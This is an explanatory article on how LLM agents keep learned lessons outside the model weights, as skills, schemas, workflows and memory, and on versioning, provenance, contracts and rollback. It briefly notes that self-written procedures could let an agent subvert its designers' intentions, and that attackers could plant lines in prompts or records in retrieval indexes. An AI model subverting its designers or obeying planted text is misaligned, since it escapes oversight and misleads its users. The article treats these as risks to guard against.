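# Tools, schemas and workflows as the memory of LLM agents: versions, provenance and rollback

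## How an agent can learn while its model stays fixed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. An LLM agent is a larger program built around such a model. It searches files, runs commands or edits code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Many agents also learn from their work, and a growing number do so without changing the model. They store what they learn outside it, as scripts, written instructions, data formats and step-by-step procedures that a person can open in a text editor.

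Engineers like this arrangement because they hope to read what the agent has learned, undo it when it is wrong, and keep it when they replace the model with a newer one. Most of the evidence on how well the design meets these hopes is very recent.

### The parts of an agent

A model's *weights* are the numerical parameters, often billions of them, that training sets. A *frozen model* is one whose weights stay fixed while the agent around it learns. The *context window* is the text that the model can take into account in one call, including instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and results so far. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as "stateless", meaning that they carry no information over from one call to the next. Anything that should affect the output therefore has to be in the weights or in the context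 window.

A *tool call* is model output, in an agreed format, that names a function and the values to run it with. The software around the model, called the *harness*, intercepts the call, runs the function and appends the result to the context window. The model then continues from the longer text. This cycle is the *agent loop*, and it may repeat many times before a task ends.

JSON is a common text format for structured data. A *JSON schema* describes which fields a piece of JSON must have and what type of value each may hold, in a form that a program can check. The schema for an install tool might require a package name and allow a version number, both as text strings. A *workflow* fixes the steps of a task, their order and what passes between them. For example, an install workflow might read the project's list of dependencies, choose a version, install it and then run the tests.

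Suppose a coding agent works on a project that forbids version 2 of a library because it breaks the project's code. The agent issues a tool call that gives the package name but no version. The installer fetches the newest release, 2.3, and the tests fail. A developer points out the rule, and the agent installs 1.9 instead. The next morning, with a fresh context window, the agent installs 2.3 again. Taking the newest release is a sensible default in most projects, so the model itself may be mostly fine. The agent repeats the mistake because it had no place to save the correction for later sessions.

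### Two places to keep the lesson

The developer could put the correction into the weights by training the model further on examples of the right behaviour. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, acknowledge that knowledge in the weights needs no lookup when the model runs and tends to generalise well across tasks. But this method is poorly suited to one project's rule about one library. Changing a single fact means retraining the model or editing its weights directly, and either can damage other abilities. Nobody can find the rule in the weights afterwards, because the knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. The same weights may also serve other projects, some of which need version 2.

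The alternative is to store something outside the model that the next run will use. This could be a line in the project's instruction file, which many harnesses load at the start of a session, a stricter schema that requires the version number, or a small script that looks up the permitted version before installing anything. Each of these is an *artifact*, a stored object outside the base model's weights that a later run can read or execute and that changes what the agent does. The *library* is the set of artifacts the agent can draw on at a given time. (The word also means a package of reusable code, as in the example.) Sumers and colleagues note that storing language in this way is "cheaper and quicker than parameter updates". A developer who regrets adding a line to the instruction file can also delete it.

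*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes this kind of learning as a step from Lₜ, the library at time t, to Lₜ₊₁, with the weights held constant. A trigger, such as a failed task, a user's edit or a timer, starts the step. A signal, such as a test result or a written criticism, guides the choice of edit, which may add an entry, refine one, merge two or remove one. In the package example, Lₜ contains nothing about versions, the developer's complaint is both trigger and signal, and Lₜ₊₁ contains the rule. If Lₜ₊₁ always equals Lₜ, the library is static and the agent does not learn in this sense.

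One can write the agent's next action a as a draw from a probability distribution:

a ~ P(a | x, W, H, Lₜ)

Here x is the current task and what the agent has observed so far, W is the weights and H is the harness. If W, H, the task and its surroundings all stay the same, only a change in the library can shift the distribution. In this sense, the agent learns while its model stays fixed. What the agent does still depends on W and H as well as the library.

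H is easy to overlook. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used nine coding tasks that each depended on one specific rule, and supplied the same rules under several combinations of harness, file name and model, with four runs of each. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file named CLAUDE.md and ignores one named AGENTS.md. It followed a rule about JavaScript headers in all four runs when the rule was in CLAUDE.md, and in none when it was in AGENTS.md. Agents followed a rule about writing tests first in all four runs under the Codex harness, with either of two models, in two of four under OpenCode and Pi, and in none under Aider, even when Aider received the file. Four runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a drop from four to zero. A developer who writes the version rule into the wrong file changes the project's folder but not the agent's behaviour.

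### Older forms of the idea

AI researchers have long wanted to separate what a program knows from the machinery that applies it. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an *expert system* that advised physicians on antibiotics. Its two main parts were a knowledge base, which held rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C", and an inference engine, which worked backwards from a question through the rules to the data that would settle it. The project's own history, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, claims that no earlier AI program had kept so much specialist knowledge so clearly apart from its inference procedures. The medical experts could follow and criticise a chain of rules, and because the rules were modular, they could quickly see the effect of a change.

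In the autumn of 1974, Bill van Melle began testing whether MYCIN's inference engine was really separate from its medical knowledge by using it without that knowledge. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how he wrote fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn, using a 1975 Pontiac service manual. The experiment went well enough that the group built EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without its medical knowledge, as a base for other expert systems. The horn was an easy case because its rules involved no uncertainty, so much of MYCIN's apparatus for weighing evidence went unused. According to a footnote, the exercise also exposed shortcuts in the code, which sometimes treated "organism" as a synonym for "cause", so some medical knowledge had unintentionally ended up in the engine. The separation between an agent's library and its model might be similarly incomplete, which would matter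 when moving the library to another model.

People wrote MYCIN's rules, but Soar and ACT-R could also learn their own. Both are long-lived *cognitive architectures*, general designs for an intelligent agent that draw on theories of the human mind. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that both have a declarative memory for facts and experiences and a procedural memory for knowledge about how to act. Each rule in procedural memory has conditions that test the agent's current picture of its situation and actions that change that picture. Learning can change what the memories hold, but not the modules or the connections between them. Soar can add new rules to its procedural memory, which Sumers and colleagues liken to a program updating its own source code.

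For this kind of learning, both Soar and ACT-R needed a record of where a result came from before they could turn it into a reusable procedure. When a rule in Soar produces a new element in working memory, Laird writes, the architecture saves a copy of that rule as it applied in that case. ACT-R keeps track of the last rule that fired so that it can merge that rule with the next one.

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, gave a more exact account of a reusable procedure. In this field, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines such a procedure, called an *option*, as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. For example, an option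 for opening a door is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it ends once the door is open. An agent can run one option after another or learn a further policy that chooses among options.

The package lesson has the same three parts. It applies when a task calls for a new dependency; its policy is to look up the permitted versions and install one; it ends when the installed version complies or when no permitted version exists. Sutton and colleagues stressed that options can be inspected and changed, whereas the theory they built on had treated such extended actions as indivisible. An option is still a policy within a mathematical model of an environment. Li starts from the triple and adds what a stored file needs in practice, including a way to edit it after deployment, a test before it enters the library and a history of its versions.

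Sumers and colleagues applied much of this older work to language agents. They observed that an LLM resembles a rule system with probabilistic rules. Given a string X, it produces X followed by some Y, and the weights determine how likely each Y is. A language agent therefore has two procedural memories, one implicit in the weights and one explicit in the agent's code, and it can learn by changing either. They also warned that writing to procedural memory is "significantly riskier" than storing facts or past events, because it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

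LLM agents lack some of the protections that older systems had. Soar's architecture kept the types of memory apart. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that in an LLM agent, facts, records of events and procedures are often all text in one store, with only a tag to tell them apart. Nothing in such a store prevents a procedure from overwriting a fact.

### Rapid growth, and the end of the fresh start

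Research on libraries that change with experience is young and has grown abruptly. Li assembled a set of 124 papers up to 31 May 2026. Two date from 2023, the year of Voyager and LATM, early systems that stored programs for reuse. Nineteen date from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026, so an average month of 2026 produced slightly more papers than all of 2025. Li does not claim that the set is exhaustive, and the selection rules affect the counts. No paper from 2024 passed the filtering, although Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 system that extracted reusable workflows from past tasks. The search also relied heavily on preprints, which may have made the rise look steeper, but the number of papers has almost certainly grown.

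The growth changes what a designer has to worry about. Ding and colleagues describe the older arrangement as an episodic contract, in which the agent receives a task, works on it and resets. The designer can consider each episode separately, and the agent is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised. An agent that forgets everything cannot act on a permission that lapsed last month and needs no way to withdraw permissions, so it meets such requirements "vacuously", as they put it.

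If an agent keeps state between sessions, any argument that it is safe has to cover that saved state as well. A cached credential may grant access long after the user meant it to end. An old preference may silently fill in the settings of a tool call. A procedure that worked once may run again in a situation it no longer fits. Checking the current prompt catches none of these problems, because they come from state saved in an earlier session.

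Suppose the coding agent stores the rule "install only version 1" in March. In June the developers port the project to version 2, but nobody updates the rule. The agent keeps installing version 1 because of what it learned, while an agent with no memory would have correctly installed the newest release.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on LibEvolutionEval, a benchmark of coding tasks that depend on a library's version. They gave the agents documentation for the required version, documentation for other versions only, or no documentation.

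| Documents supplied | Torch tasks passed | Matplotlib tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Required version | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| None | 71.1% | 58.7% |
| Other versions only | 37.8% | 52.7% |

On Torch, a machine-learning library, the right documents added 4.5 percentage points and the wrong ones subtracted 33.3. On Matplotlib, a plotting library, the gain and the loss were about equal. These results show that an agent can do much worse with outdated material than with none. However, the experimenters supplied the documents, and a real store would usually hold a mixture of versions, so the figures don't measure how much a stale lesson would hurt performance in ordinary use.

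Ding and colleagues accept that short-lived state is disposable and that overwriting a wrong entry is enough to repair it. They argue for stricter controls only for state that an agent both keeps and acts on in ways that matter. The version rule meets both conditions, since it decides what software enters the project. Overwriting it in June would fix the next installation, but it would not fix any script the agent had already written on the assumption of version 1.

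## What counts as an artifact, and how it differs from a memory, a tool and a skill

Researchers disagree about what to call the things an agent stores. Zhang and colleagues use "agent memory" for rule files, records of past work and outside documentation. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also includes "parametric" memory, which is held in a model's weights. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that an agent's whole memory system can count as a tool that adapts. Someone who hears that the version rule is "in memory" therefore learns little about how to check or remove it.

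The term *artifact* is more useful here because it depends on what a stored object does, regardless of whether the object is in a database, a code repository or a folder of notes. *Where It Lives Is Not What It Is*, a position paper on this vocabulary, makes the same distinction.

In practice, it makes sense to count a file as an artifact if later runs can use it, and to measure its effect separately by comparing runs with and without it. In the rule-following experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents obeyed a rule against calling os.system, a Python function that runs shell commands, in all four runs under every method of delivery. They also obeyed it when the harness supplied no rules, so the rule probably changed nothing. In another task, no agent in any run followed a rule marked in the file as the highest priority. Either rule might still matter to a different model, so the file can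 count as an artifact even if its rules had no effect here.

Taken literally, the definition covers every source file a coding agent reads. The position paper narrows it to include only state that people or programs have produced, selected, revised or maintained in response to experience, correction or something similar. A package installer is ordinarily part of the agent's surroundings. If the developers change its default after the failed tests, that change records a lesson and falls within the definition.

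*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) uses *artifact* in a broader technical sense, to mean a feature of the environment from which an agent can reliably recover something about its past, such as a folded page in a book. This kind of artifact can exist without anyone writing down a lesson.

### Four properties

*Where It Lives* describes an artifact by its storage substrate, representational form, lineage and behavioural authority.

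*Storage substrate* is where the artifact is stored, such as a file, a database or a registry of prompts. It determines little beyond who can access the artifact and how to delete or restore it. For example, one repository can hold a paragraph of advice, a script that blocks installations and a pointer to a trained model.

*Representational form* is how the artifact carries its content. Prose needs a language model to interpret it. A *symbolic* artifact, such as code or a schema, has parts that some program interprets with definite consequences. File type alone doesn't determine the form, since a JSON file that only a language model reads works much like prose. A numerical artifact ("distributed-parametric" in the paper) consists of learned or computed numbers, and nobody can trace its effect to one readable part. By default, people review prose by reading it, symbolic artifacts by testing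 them, and numerical ones by trying inputs and observing the results.

An artifact's *lineage* is what it came from and whether it is an original or a derived copy. A developer needs it to know what else to check when a source changes.

*Behavioural authority* covers which component uses the artifact, through which channel, and with what force. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) shows how this varies within Claude Code. The harness always loads CLAUDE.md, but the model may ignore its contents. A *hook* is a command that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as before each tool call, and it can block the call. A developer could put the version rule in either place, but only the hook would reliably stop the agent from installing 2.3.

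Many stored objects have several working parts, so the paper applies the four properties to each part separately. It reports no test of the scheme. In *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the paper, its author grants that form alone may account for most of the distinctions. That seems to underrate the other three properties. For example, a note and a prompt can both be prose, but only the prompt, which a program generated from a document, goes out of date when someone edits that document.

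### One lesson in five forms

The paper's own example is a coding agent that mishandles dependencies, and its five forms fit the version rule well.

A *reflection* is a note the agent writes after the failed tests, such as "version 2 broke the build, use version 1". It serves as advice, but only if a later search finds it. The *project workflow* is the written procedure for installing packages, including a step for checking the permitted version, and the model receives it as an instruction. The *conflict-checking script* compares the requested version with the permitted one and rejects the request if they differ.

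The *prompt with required sections* is a template derived from the workflow. The model reads the template's section on version limits as an instruction, while validation code checks that the section is present. A *retrieval index* influences which notes reach the model by helping the harness find relevant ones. It holds *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

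| Form | How to review it | What makes it invalid | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Read it, and check which searches find it | A correction, or the end of the rule | Delete the record and refresh any index that covers it |
| Project workflow | Have a person review it and check that it is current | A change of policy or procedure | Revert to an earlier version or replace it |
| Conflict-checking script | Run unit and integration tests | A change of policy or tooling | Revert the commit or switch the script off |
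| Prompt with required sections | Read it, then test the validation and the assembled prompt | A change to the source workflow | Remove or regenerate the registry entry |
| Retrieval index | Read the records and probe the search results | Planted records, drift or withdrawn sources | Rebuild it or restore an earlier deployment, and check that hosted copies are gone |

When the project moves to version 2 in June, the script rejects every correct installation, so someone will notice within a day. The reflection may go unnoticed for months, because it misleads the agent only when a search retrieves it. Even a careful developer can miss the outdated prompt. They can correct the workflow, see the right text in the repository, and still have an agent that follows the old rule because nobody regenerated the prompt.

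*Where It Lives* recommends leaving rare or uncertain lessons as prose with little authority, and turning frequent, stable or safety-critical ones into checks. Prose is easy to write, but the model has to read and interpret it again in every run. A script takes more work to specify and covers fewer cases, but it runs quickly and gives repeatable results. The version rule is a good candidate for a script because it is easy to state exactly and applies to every installation.

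Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Demystifying Agent Skills* that the form of a lesson affects performance. They collected successful and failed runs of coding agents and turned the same runs into either cleaned-up records of the steps or written skills in the SKILL.md format. The skills did better by 6.06 percentage points in matched comparisons.

Results vary widely around this average. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, the Codex agent passed 59.4% of trials with no stored experience, 44.5% with records of five successful runs, and 75.5% with a skill made from the same five runs. Records did better than the skill for Gemini CLI on Terminal-Bench-Pro, where both came from two successful and three failed runs. The agent passed 68.5% of trials with the records and 50.8% with the skill.

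The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because turning runs into a skill also removes dead ends, and the agents found the skills as files in their environment instead of receiving the full text at the start. Still, it strongly suggests that the usefulness of stored experience depends on its form. Codex did worse with the step records than with no stored experience.

### What papers call a skill

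"Skill" is used at least as loosely as "memory". Li distinguishes six senses in current papers, which the version rule can illustrate:

- a program, such as a function that looks up the permitted version
- a short lesson in prose, such as "check the version file before installing"
- a SKILL.md package, which combines instructions with optional code
- an adapter, a set of trained numbers that alters how the model behaves
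- a record of a past run that the agent can retrieve
- a label declaring that an agent can manage dependencies.

People can read and edit programs, lessons and packages directly, but they can change an adapter only by training it further, and it works only with compatible models. Li treats records and labels as boundary cases, since a record is a skill only if the agent can invoke it, and a label alone has no body to edit or test. For libraries that people are meant to read, it is more useful to define a *skill* more narrowly than Li does, as an artifact that holds a reusable procedure in prose, code or both.

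Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, offer a formal definition:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C tests whether the skill suits the current observation and goal. The policy π uses the observation and the history so far to select an action or another skill to call. T determines when to stop. These three match the parts of an option in reinforcement learning. R is an interface with a name, parameters and return values, so that an agent or another program can call the skill explicitly.

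Under this definition, a tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. A plan is normally used for one session. A record in *episodic memory* describes what happened, while a skill describes how to do something.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using web search as an example. A bare search function is a tool, but it becomes part of a skill when its wrapper checks for errors, falls back to an archived copy after a timeout and extracts the text from the page.

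Li instead distinguishes tools from skills by whether they take part in the step from Lₜ to Lₜ₊₁. A tool normally comes from outside, and the agent decides when to call it but doesn't learn its contents. A function is a skill if the agent proposes it, tests it, stores it and revises it after failures. The same Python function for looking up the permitted version is thus a tool if the platform team ships it with the harness, and a skill if the agent wrote it after the failed tests and maintains it in its library.

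These tests can classify the same code differently. A one-line lookup that the agent wrote itself is a skill under Li's test, which goes by origin, but looks like a tool under the structural test of Jiang, Li and colleagues, because it has no steps or stopping rule. A vendor's elaborate search wrapper gets the opposite classification under each test. Li's test is better for questions about versions and rollback, because it identifies the code that learning can change. The structural test is more useful for predicting what the code will do when it runs.

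The boundary between skills and memories is no firmer. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes work that places raw records, skills and rules on a single scale, from least to most compressed. A note on how the last installation succeeded could fall between a record and a skill. This overlap makes experiments harder to interpret. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that an agent given a skill may already remember a successful attempt at the same task, and it is an open question whether the skill still helps then.

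### The SKILL.md package

Anthropic introduced the best-known format for skills in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard in December 2025. A skill in this format is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, and often scripts, reference documents or templates as well. The file starts with a short block of structured data. One for the version rule might begin like this:

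```
---
name: install-dependency
description: Installs packages at permitted versions. Use when adding or updating a dependency.
---
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires both fields, with limits of 64 characters for the name and 1,024 for the description. Instructions in ordinary prose follow.

The agent loads the package in stages, an arrangement called *progressive disclosure*:

1. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context window, at a cost of about 100 tokens each. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
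2. If the model judges that a skill fits the task, it opens the full SKILL.md file, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
3. The model then opens other documents or runs scripts from the folder as the task requires.

Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Its instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which the model opens only when it needs them. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields. The model can run the script without reading either its code or the PDF, so only the result takes up room in the context window.

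Staged loading lets an agent keep many skills available without loading them all in full, but each stage depends on the model's choice. If a skill's description is vague, the model may never open the instructions. Destefanis describes this selection as probabilistic, though a user can also call a skill directly by name. Even after opening the instructions, the model may skip a step. A conflict-checking script is therefore less binding inside a skill than when a hook runs it.

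The parts also need different kinds of review. Destefanis notes that a skill's instructions do nothing until a model reads them, so a developer has to run the model on sample tasks and measure how often it succeeds. A script from the same folder can have ordinary unit tests.

The specification does not require a version number, which is surprising given how much depends on these files. Its example puts one in an optional metadata field. It also has no required field for where a skill came from or which tests it passed, so a team that wants this information has to record it another way.

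### Six questions about a stored item

Ding and colleagues start from a wider category than artifacts, which they call persistent state. It includes permissions, credentials and unfinished commitments as well as lessons. They propose six questions to ask about any stored item. Here are possible answers for the rule "install only version 1", saved in March:

| Property | Question | Answer for the version rule |
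|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits it to influence an action? | The developer who stated it, until the project drops the rule |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools or periods does it cover? | Installations in this project |
| Mutability | Can it change, expire or give way to a newer item? | Yes, and it should end when the project moves to version 2 |
| Provenance | What source, time and changes produced it? | A developer's complaint after failed tests in March |
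| Recoverability | Is it possible to undo what followed from it? | Only partly, since scripts written for version 1 need their own repairs |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy on which software to install |

"Authority" has a different meaning here from the one in *Where It Lives*. Ding and colleagues are asking about permission, whereas behavioural authority concerns the force with which an artifact acts. A line planted by an attacker in a high-priority prompt has plenty of force and no permission. (Who may grant permission, and how a harness can enforce it, is a separate problem.)

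The lists are best used together because each omits something useful. The six questions leave out form, which indicates whether to read, test or probe an artifact. They do cover scope and mutability, which have no direct counterpart among the four properties. Scope matters because getting it wrong would be enough to apply the version rule to projects that need version 2.

Ding and colleagues treat the six properties as related. They argue that the more directly an item can cause action, the stronger its authority, provenance and recoverability should be. Of the 435 works they coded, 160 addressed mutability and only 72 addressed authority, the least covered of the six.

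### Hard cases

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of additional numbers trained while the base model's original weights stay unchanged. It can be stored as a separate file with its own version number, and removing it restores the old behaviour unless someone has merged it into the base weights. It counts as an artifact because it lies outside the base weights and changes what the agent does. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* nevertheless groups adapters with weights, which is the better grouping for some purposes. Although an adapter is easy to remove, nobody can read a rule about version 2 in it, and it won't work with an incompatible model. The model that runs is the base plus the adapter, so calling it frozen would be misleading.

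A chat transcript of the failed installation isn't an artifact if the developers keep it only for their own records. It becomes one if the harness searches old transcripts and passes extracts to the model. It would still be a poor place to store the version rule, because it contains both the mistaken installation of 2.3 and the later correction, and a search might return only the mistake. Rosen and Rosen (2026) make a related complaint in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, that transcripts are readable but hard to revise in one place.

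*Where It Lives* explicitly excludes a backup that no run ever reads, and Ding and colleagues likewise call state that an agent writes but never reads "inert". This exclusion depends on how people have set up the system, which they can change without editing the backup, so nobody can tell from the file alone whether it is an artifact. For example, if an administrator restores the March backup in July or lets the agent search the backup folder, the old version rule can affect installations again.

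**An embedding index** counts as something the agent has learned, even though it only helps the harness find other things, because what the harness finds affects what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues tested three memory systems on groups of coding tasks that shared a relevant history. With MemOS, the best of the three, only 79% of the shared material reached every related task at the first retrieval, and with Mem0 only 58%. An index is an artifact with a numerical form and a derived lineage. Reading every note it covers won't show which ones a search will return.

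Rosen and Rosen consider an agent that writes a policy memo on telehealth. Along the way, it produces summaries of the evidence, a table of claims grounded in those sources and a list of criteria for the recommendation. Most systems keep only the memo. Rosen and Rosen propose a data model, rather than an experiment, for preserving selected intermediate products so that later steps can use them. Each preserved product has a type, an internal structure, an address, versions, recorded dependencies and a status that marks which copy is current.

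If a later run uses the table to revise the memo, the table is an artifact. It isn't a skill, because it contains no procedure, and it may hold no general lesson. An error in it can still do as much damage as an error in a skill. If a later run relies on a wrong claim in the table, the agent will produce a faulty recommendation even if every procedure in its library is correct. A scratch table that the agent discards when it finishes the memo isn't an artifact, because no later run can rely on it.

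## What types, schemas and contracts guarantee

One response to stale or misread notes is to give stored knowledge more structure, so that a program can reject a bad entry before the agent acts on it. How much this helps depends on what the program can check.

### From a sentence to a contract

The coding agent's note, "version 2 broke the build, use version 1", is untyped text. A program can store and search it but can't notice that it fails to name the library. A *type* describes the values a field may hold, such as text, a whole number or a date. A *typed record* splits the note into named fields with stated types (the library's name here is invented):

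```
{"library": "plotlib", "permitted": "1.x", "recorded": "2026-03-12"}
```

A program can now refuse any record without a library name. A *tool signature* applies the same idea to a function. It consists of the function's name, an input schema for its arguments and an output schema for its result. Here is an input schema for the install tool that makes the version compulsory:

```
{
  "type": "object",
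  "properties": {
    "package": {"type": "string"},
    "version": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]+\\.[0-9]+$"}
  },
  "required": ["package", "version"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern matches strings such as "1.9", and the last setting makes the object *closed*, so a call with any undeclared field fails. The output schema might require a field for the installed version that uses the same pattern.

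The call that caused the original problem gave no version, so it now fails before anything runs. A call for version 2.3 still passes, because "2.3" is a well-formed version number. A developer could write plotlib's limit into the schema, but would then have to edit the schema whenever the limit changed. An argument schema cannot describe the state of the project after installation.

A contract can. The idea comes from *Hoare logic*, a method of reasoning about programs, which uses the notation {P} C {Q}. If the precondition P holds before the command C runs, the postcondition Q holds when it finishes. A contract for the install tool might add these conditions to the schema:

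```
install(package, version)
  before:  the permitted-versions file is readable     else NO_POLICY
           the file permits this version               else FORBIDDEN_VERSION
  after:   the installed version is the one requested  else WRONG_VERSION
           the project's tests pass                    else TESTS_FAILED
  if a check fails after installing: restore the previous version
```

A request for 2.3 now stops with FORBIDDEN_VERSION. When the developers port the project in June, they change the file but not the contract. Each named failure also needs a different response. After FORBIDDEN_VERSION, the agent should pick another version, and after TESTS_FAILED, someone should look at the code.

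In the *ToolGate* (2026) algorithm, the harness runs a tool only if its precondition is true, and updates its record of the task only if the result satisfies the postcondition. This keeps a bad result out of later steps, but the tool has already acted. An old package is easy to restore, but if the tool sends money or email, checking the postcondition can only detect the damage. The harness therefore has to check the important conditions before it runs the tool.

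*ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explicit contracts make skills easier to repair. The system turns a model-written skill for using a website into a goal, preconditions, steps, postconditions, recovery rules and tests for when to stop. Each step has its own check, such as whether a form field contains the text the agent typed. A failed run returns the number of the failed step and one of five codes, such as NOT_FOUND when no element on the page matches, or ASSERT_FAIL when an action completes without its expected effect. The model then edits only the part that failed.

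On MiniWoB, a benchmark of small browser tasks, agents using these repaired skills succeeded on 77.5% of tasks with one model and 81.0% with another. When the model instead rewrote the whole skill as free text after a failure, the success rates were 62.0% and 60.5%. Removing only the step that locates the fault lowered them to 65.0% and 70.0%, so much of the gain came from knowing where to edit. The method works only when a program can tell from the page whether the task succeeded, which is possible in MiniWoB but not in many real tasks.

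Real systems usually have some checks, but rarely all the ones they need. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places in 40 open-source agents where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. They gave a model a description of each place's job, without the code, and had it work out what contract was needed there. In a separate run, the same model extracted the contract that the code enforced, and human reviewers checked both. At 82% of the places, the program checked something both before and after the call, but 63% of the needed constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs.

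STORM, a system that writes research reports, for example, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No.". The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers "no" in lower case or refuses to answer.

The 63% figure depends on judgements about what each place needs, and a more lenient analyst would get a lower figure. But Weng and colleagues identified 60 weaknesses that could lead to harm and triggered 38 of them at run time. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38.

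They also rank constraints by strength. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug, and a capability-bound constraint can't fail because the model has no access to the forbidden tool. Of the constraints that programs placed in prompts, 67% were prompt-only. A contract written in a SKILL.md file is also just a request until a program enforces it.

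### Typing remembered facts

An agent's memories can have types too. When they are stored as plain text, a user's statement, the agent's guess and a search keyword may look alike in search results. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemIR, a system built to keep them apart. *Spans* are exact passages from past conversations, kept as raw evidence. *Cues* are names, times and topics that help with search. *Claims* are factual statements that a language model writes from the evidence, and only claims can count as fact.

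Every cue or claim x must satisfy this condition:

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

Here S is the set of stored spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that x cites. Each cue or claim must cite at least one span, and every span it cites must be in S. A search can match any kind of entry. MemIR then replaces each match with the claims linked to it and discards matches that have none. A model picks the most useful claims, and the answering model receives them with their sources and dates.

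This would help with the transcript of the failed installation. A plain search might return just the line where the agent installed 2.3. In MemIR, that line could reach the model only through a claim, such as "the agent installed 2.3 and the developer rejected it".

The main test used BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 conversations of around 100,000 tokens each. With GPT-4.1-mini as the main model, MemIR averaged 48.26 out of 100, and the best of five other memory systems averaged 40.68. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter conversations, another model graded the answers. MemIR scored highest on three of four question types, but on questions that combine several facts it scored 70.2, below another system's 74.8.

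The types probably contributed to these gains, but the results still depended heavily on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, MemIR averaged only about 30 on BEAM-100K. An example in the paper suggests why. A plan had moved from 3 PM to 4 PM, and the search returned a claim for each time. Both claims were valid entries because they cited real passages, so a model had to work out which one was current.

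The support condition also guarantees less than its name suggests, because it establishes that a claim cites a passage but not that the passage backs the claim up. Suppose the developer wrote "don't use version 2 here, it breaks our code". A model could record the claim "version 2 of plotlib is defective" and cite that sentence. The claim would pass, and it could mislead an agent working on a project that needs version 2. The type check won't find such errors, but Jin and colleagues have made them easier to trace, since anyone can compare the claim with its source.

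### Retrying one step of a pipeline

Schemas can also mark the boundaries between the steps of a workflow. In *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026), each stage declares which earlier results it reads and what form its own output must take. The harness saves the output only if it matches the schema. If it doesn't, the harness repeats that stage alone, with the same inputs and the error message. (Some systems compile workflows with typed steps from an agent's past runs.)

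The experiment compared this design with a single long prompt and with a fixed sequence that reran every later stage after a failure. The two tasks were diagnosing a fault in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and debugging a small program. To measure how much work recovery took, the team removed one required field from a stage's output.

| Average tokens used | Single prompt | Fixed sequence | Typed stages |
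|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Diagnosis, recovery | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |
| Debugging, normal run | 703 | 2,181 | 2,225 |
| Debugging, recovery | 703 | 933 | 460 |

Recovery took the fewest resources with typed stages in both tasks. Splitting a task into steps without selective retry made recovery take more resources than it did with a single prompt.

The recovery figures overstate the saving. In the diagnosis task, typed stages used 468 fewer tokens per failure than the single prompt, but 1,812 more on every normal run. A run would need almost four failures to offset the extra tokens, and schema failures occurred naturally in only 2 of 100 stage executions (and in none of 40 in the debugging task). However, the paper describes an input of 84,000 records, which can't have fitted into a prompt of 904 tokens. Typed stages could save far more if a pipeline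 had to reread an input that large after each failure.

All three designs solved both tasks in every run, so the experiment offers no evidence that types make answers more accurate. The clearest benefit of types here is that a developer can see which stage failed, correct a small record and resume from there, but only if someone notices the error. The harness retries the stage that chooses a package version if it leaves the version out, but if the stage outputs "2.3", the harness saves the result and goes on to the installation, whether or not 2.3 is the right version.

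### Drift as a broken contract

A skill can be correct when it is written and fail later because a package, web address or service has changed, which engineers call *drift*. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever anything mentioned in a skill changed would raise false alarms, because many mentions don't affect whether the skill works. For example, if a comment reads "tested with plotlib 1.7", the release of 1.8 is no reason to edit the skill. But a skill with a command that installs exactly version 1.9 breaks if the package registry withdraws that version.

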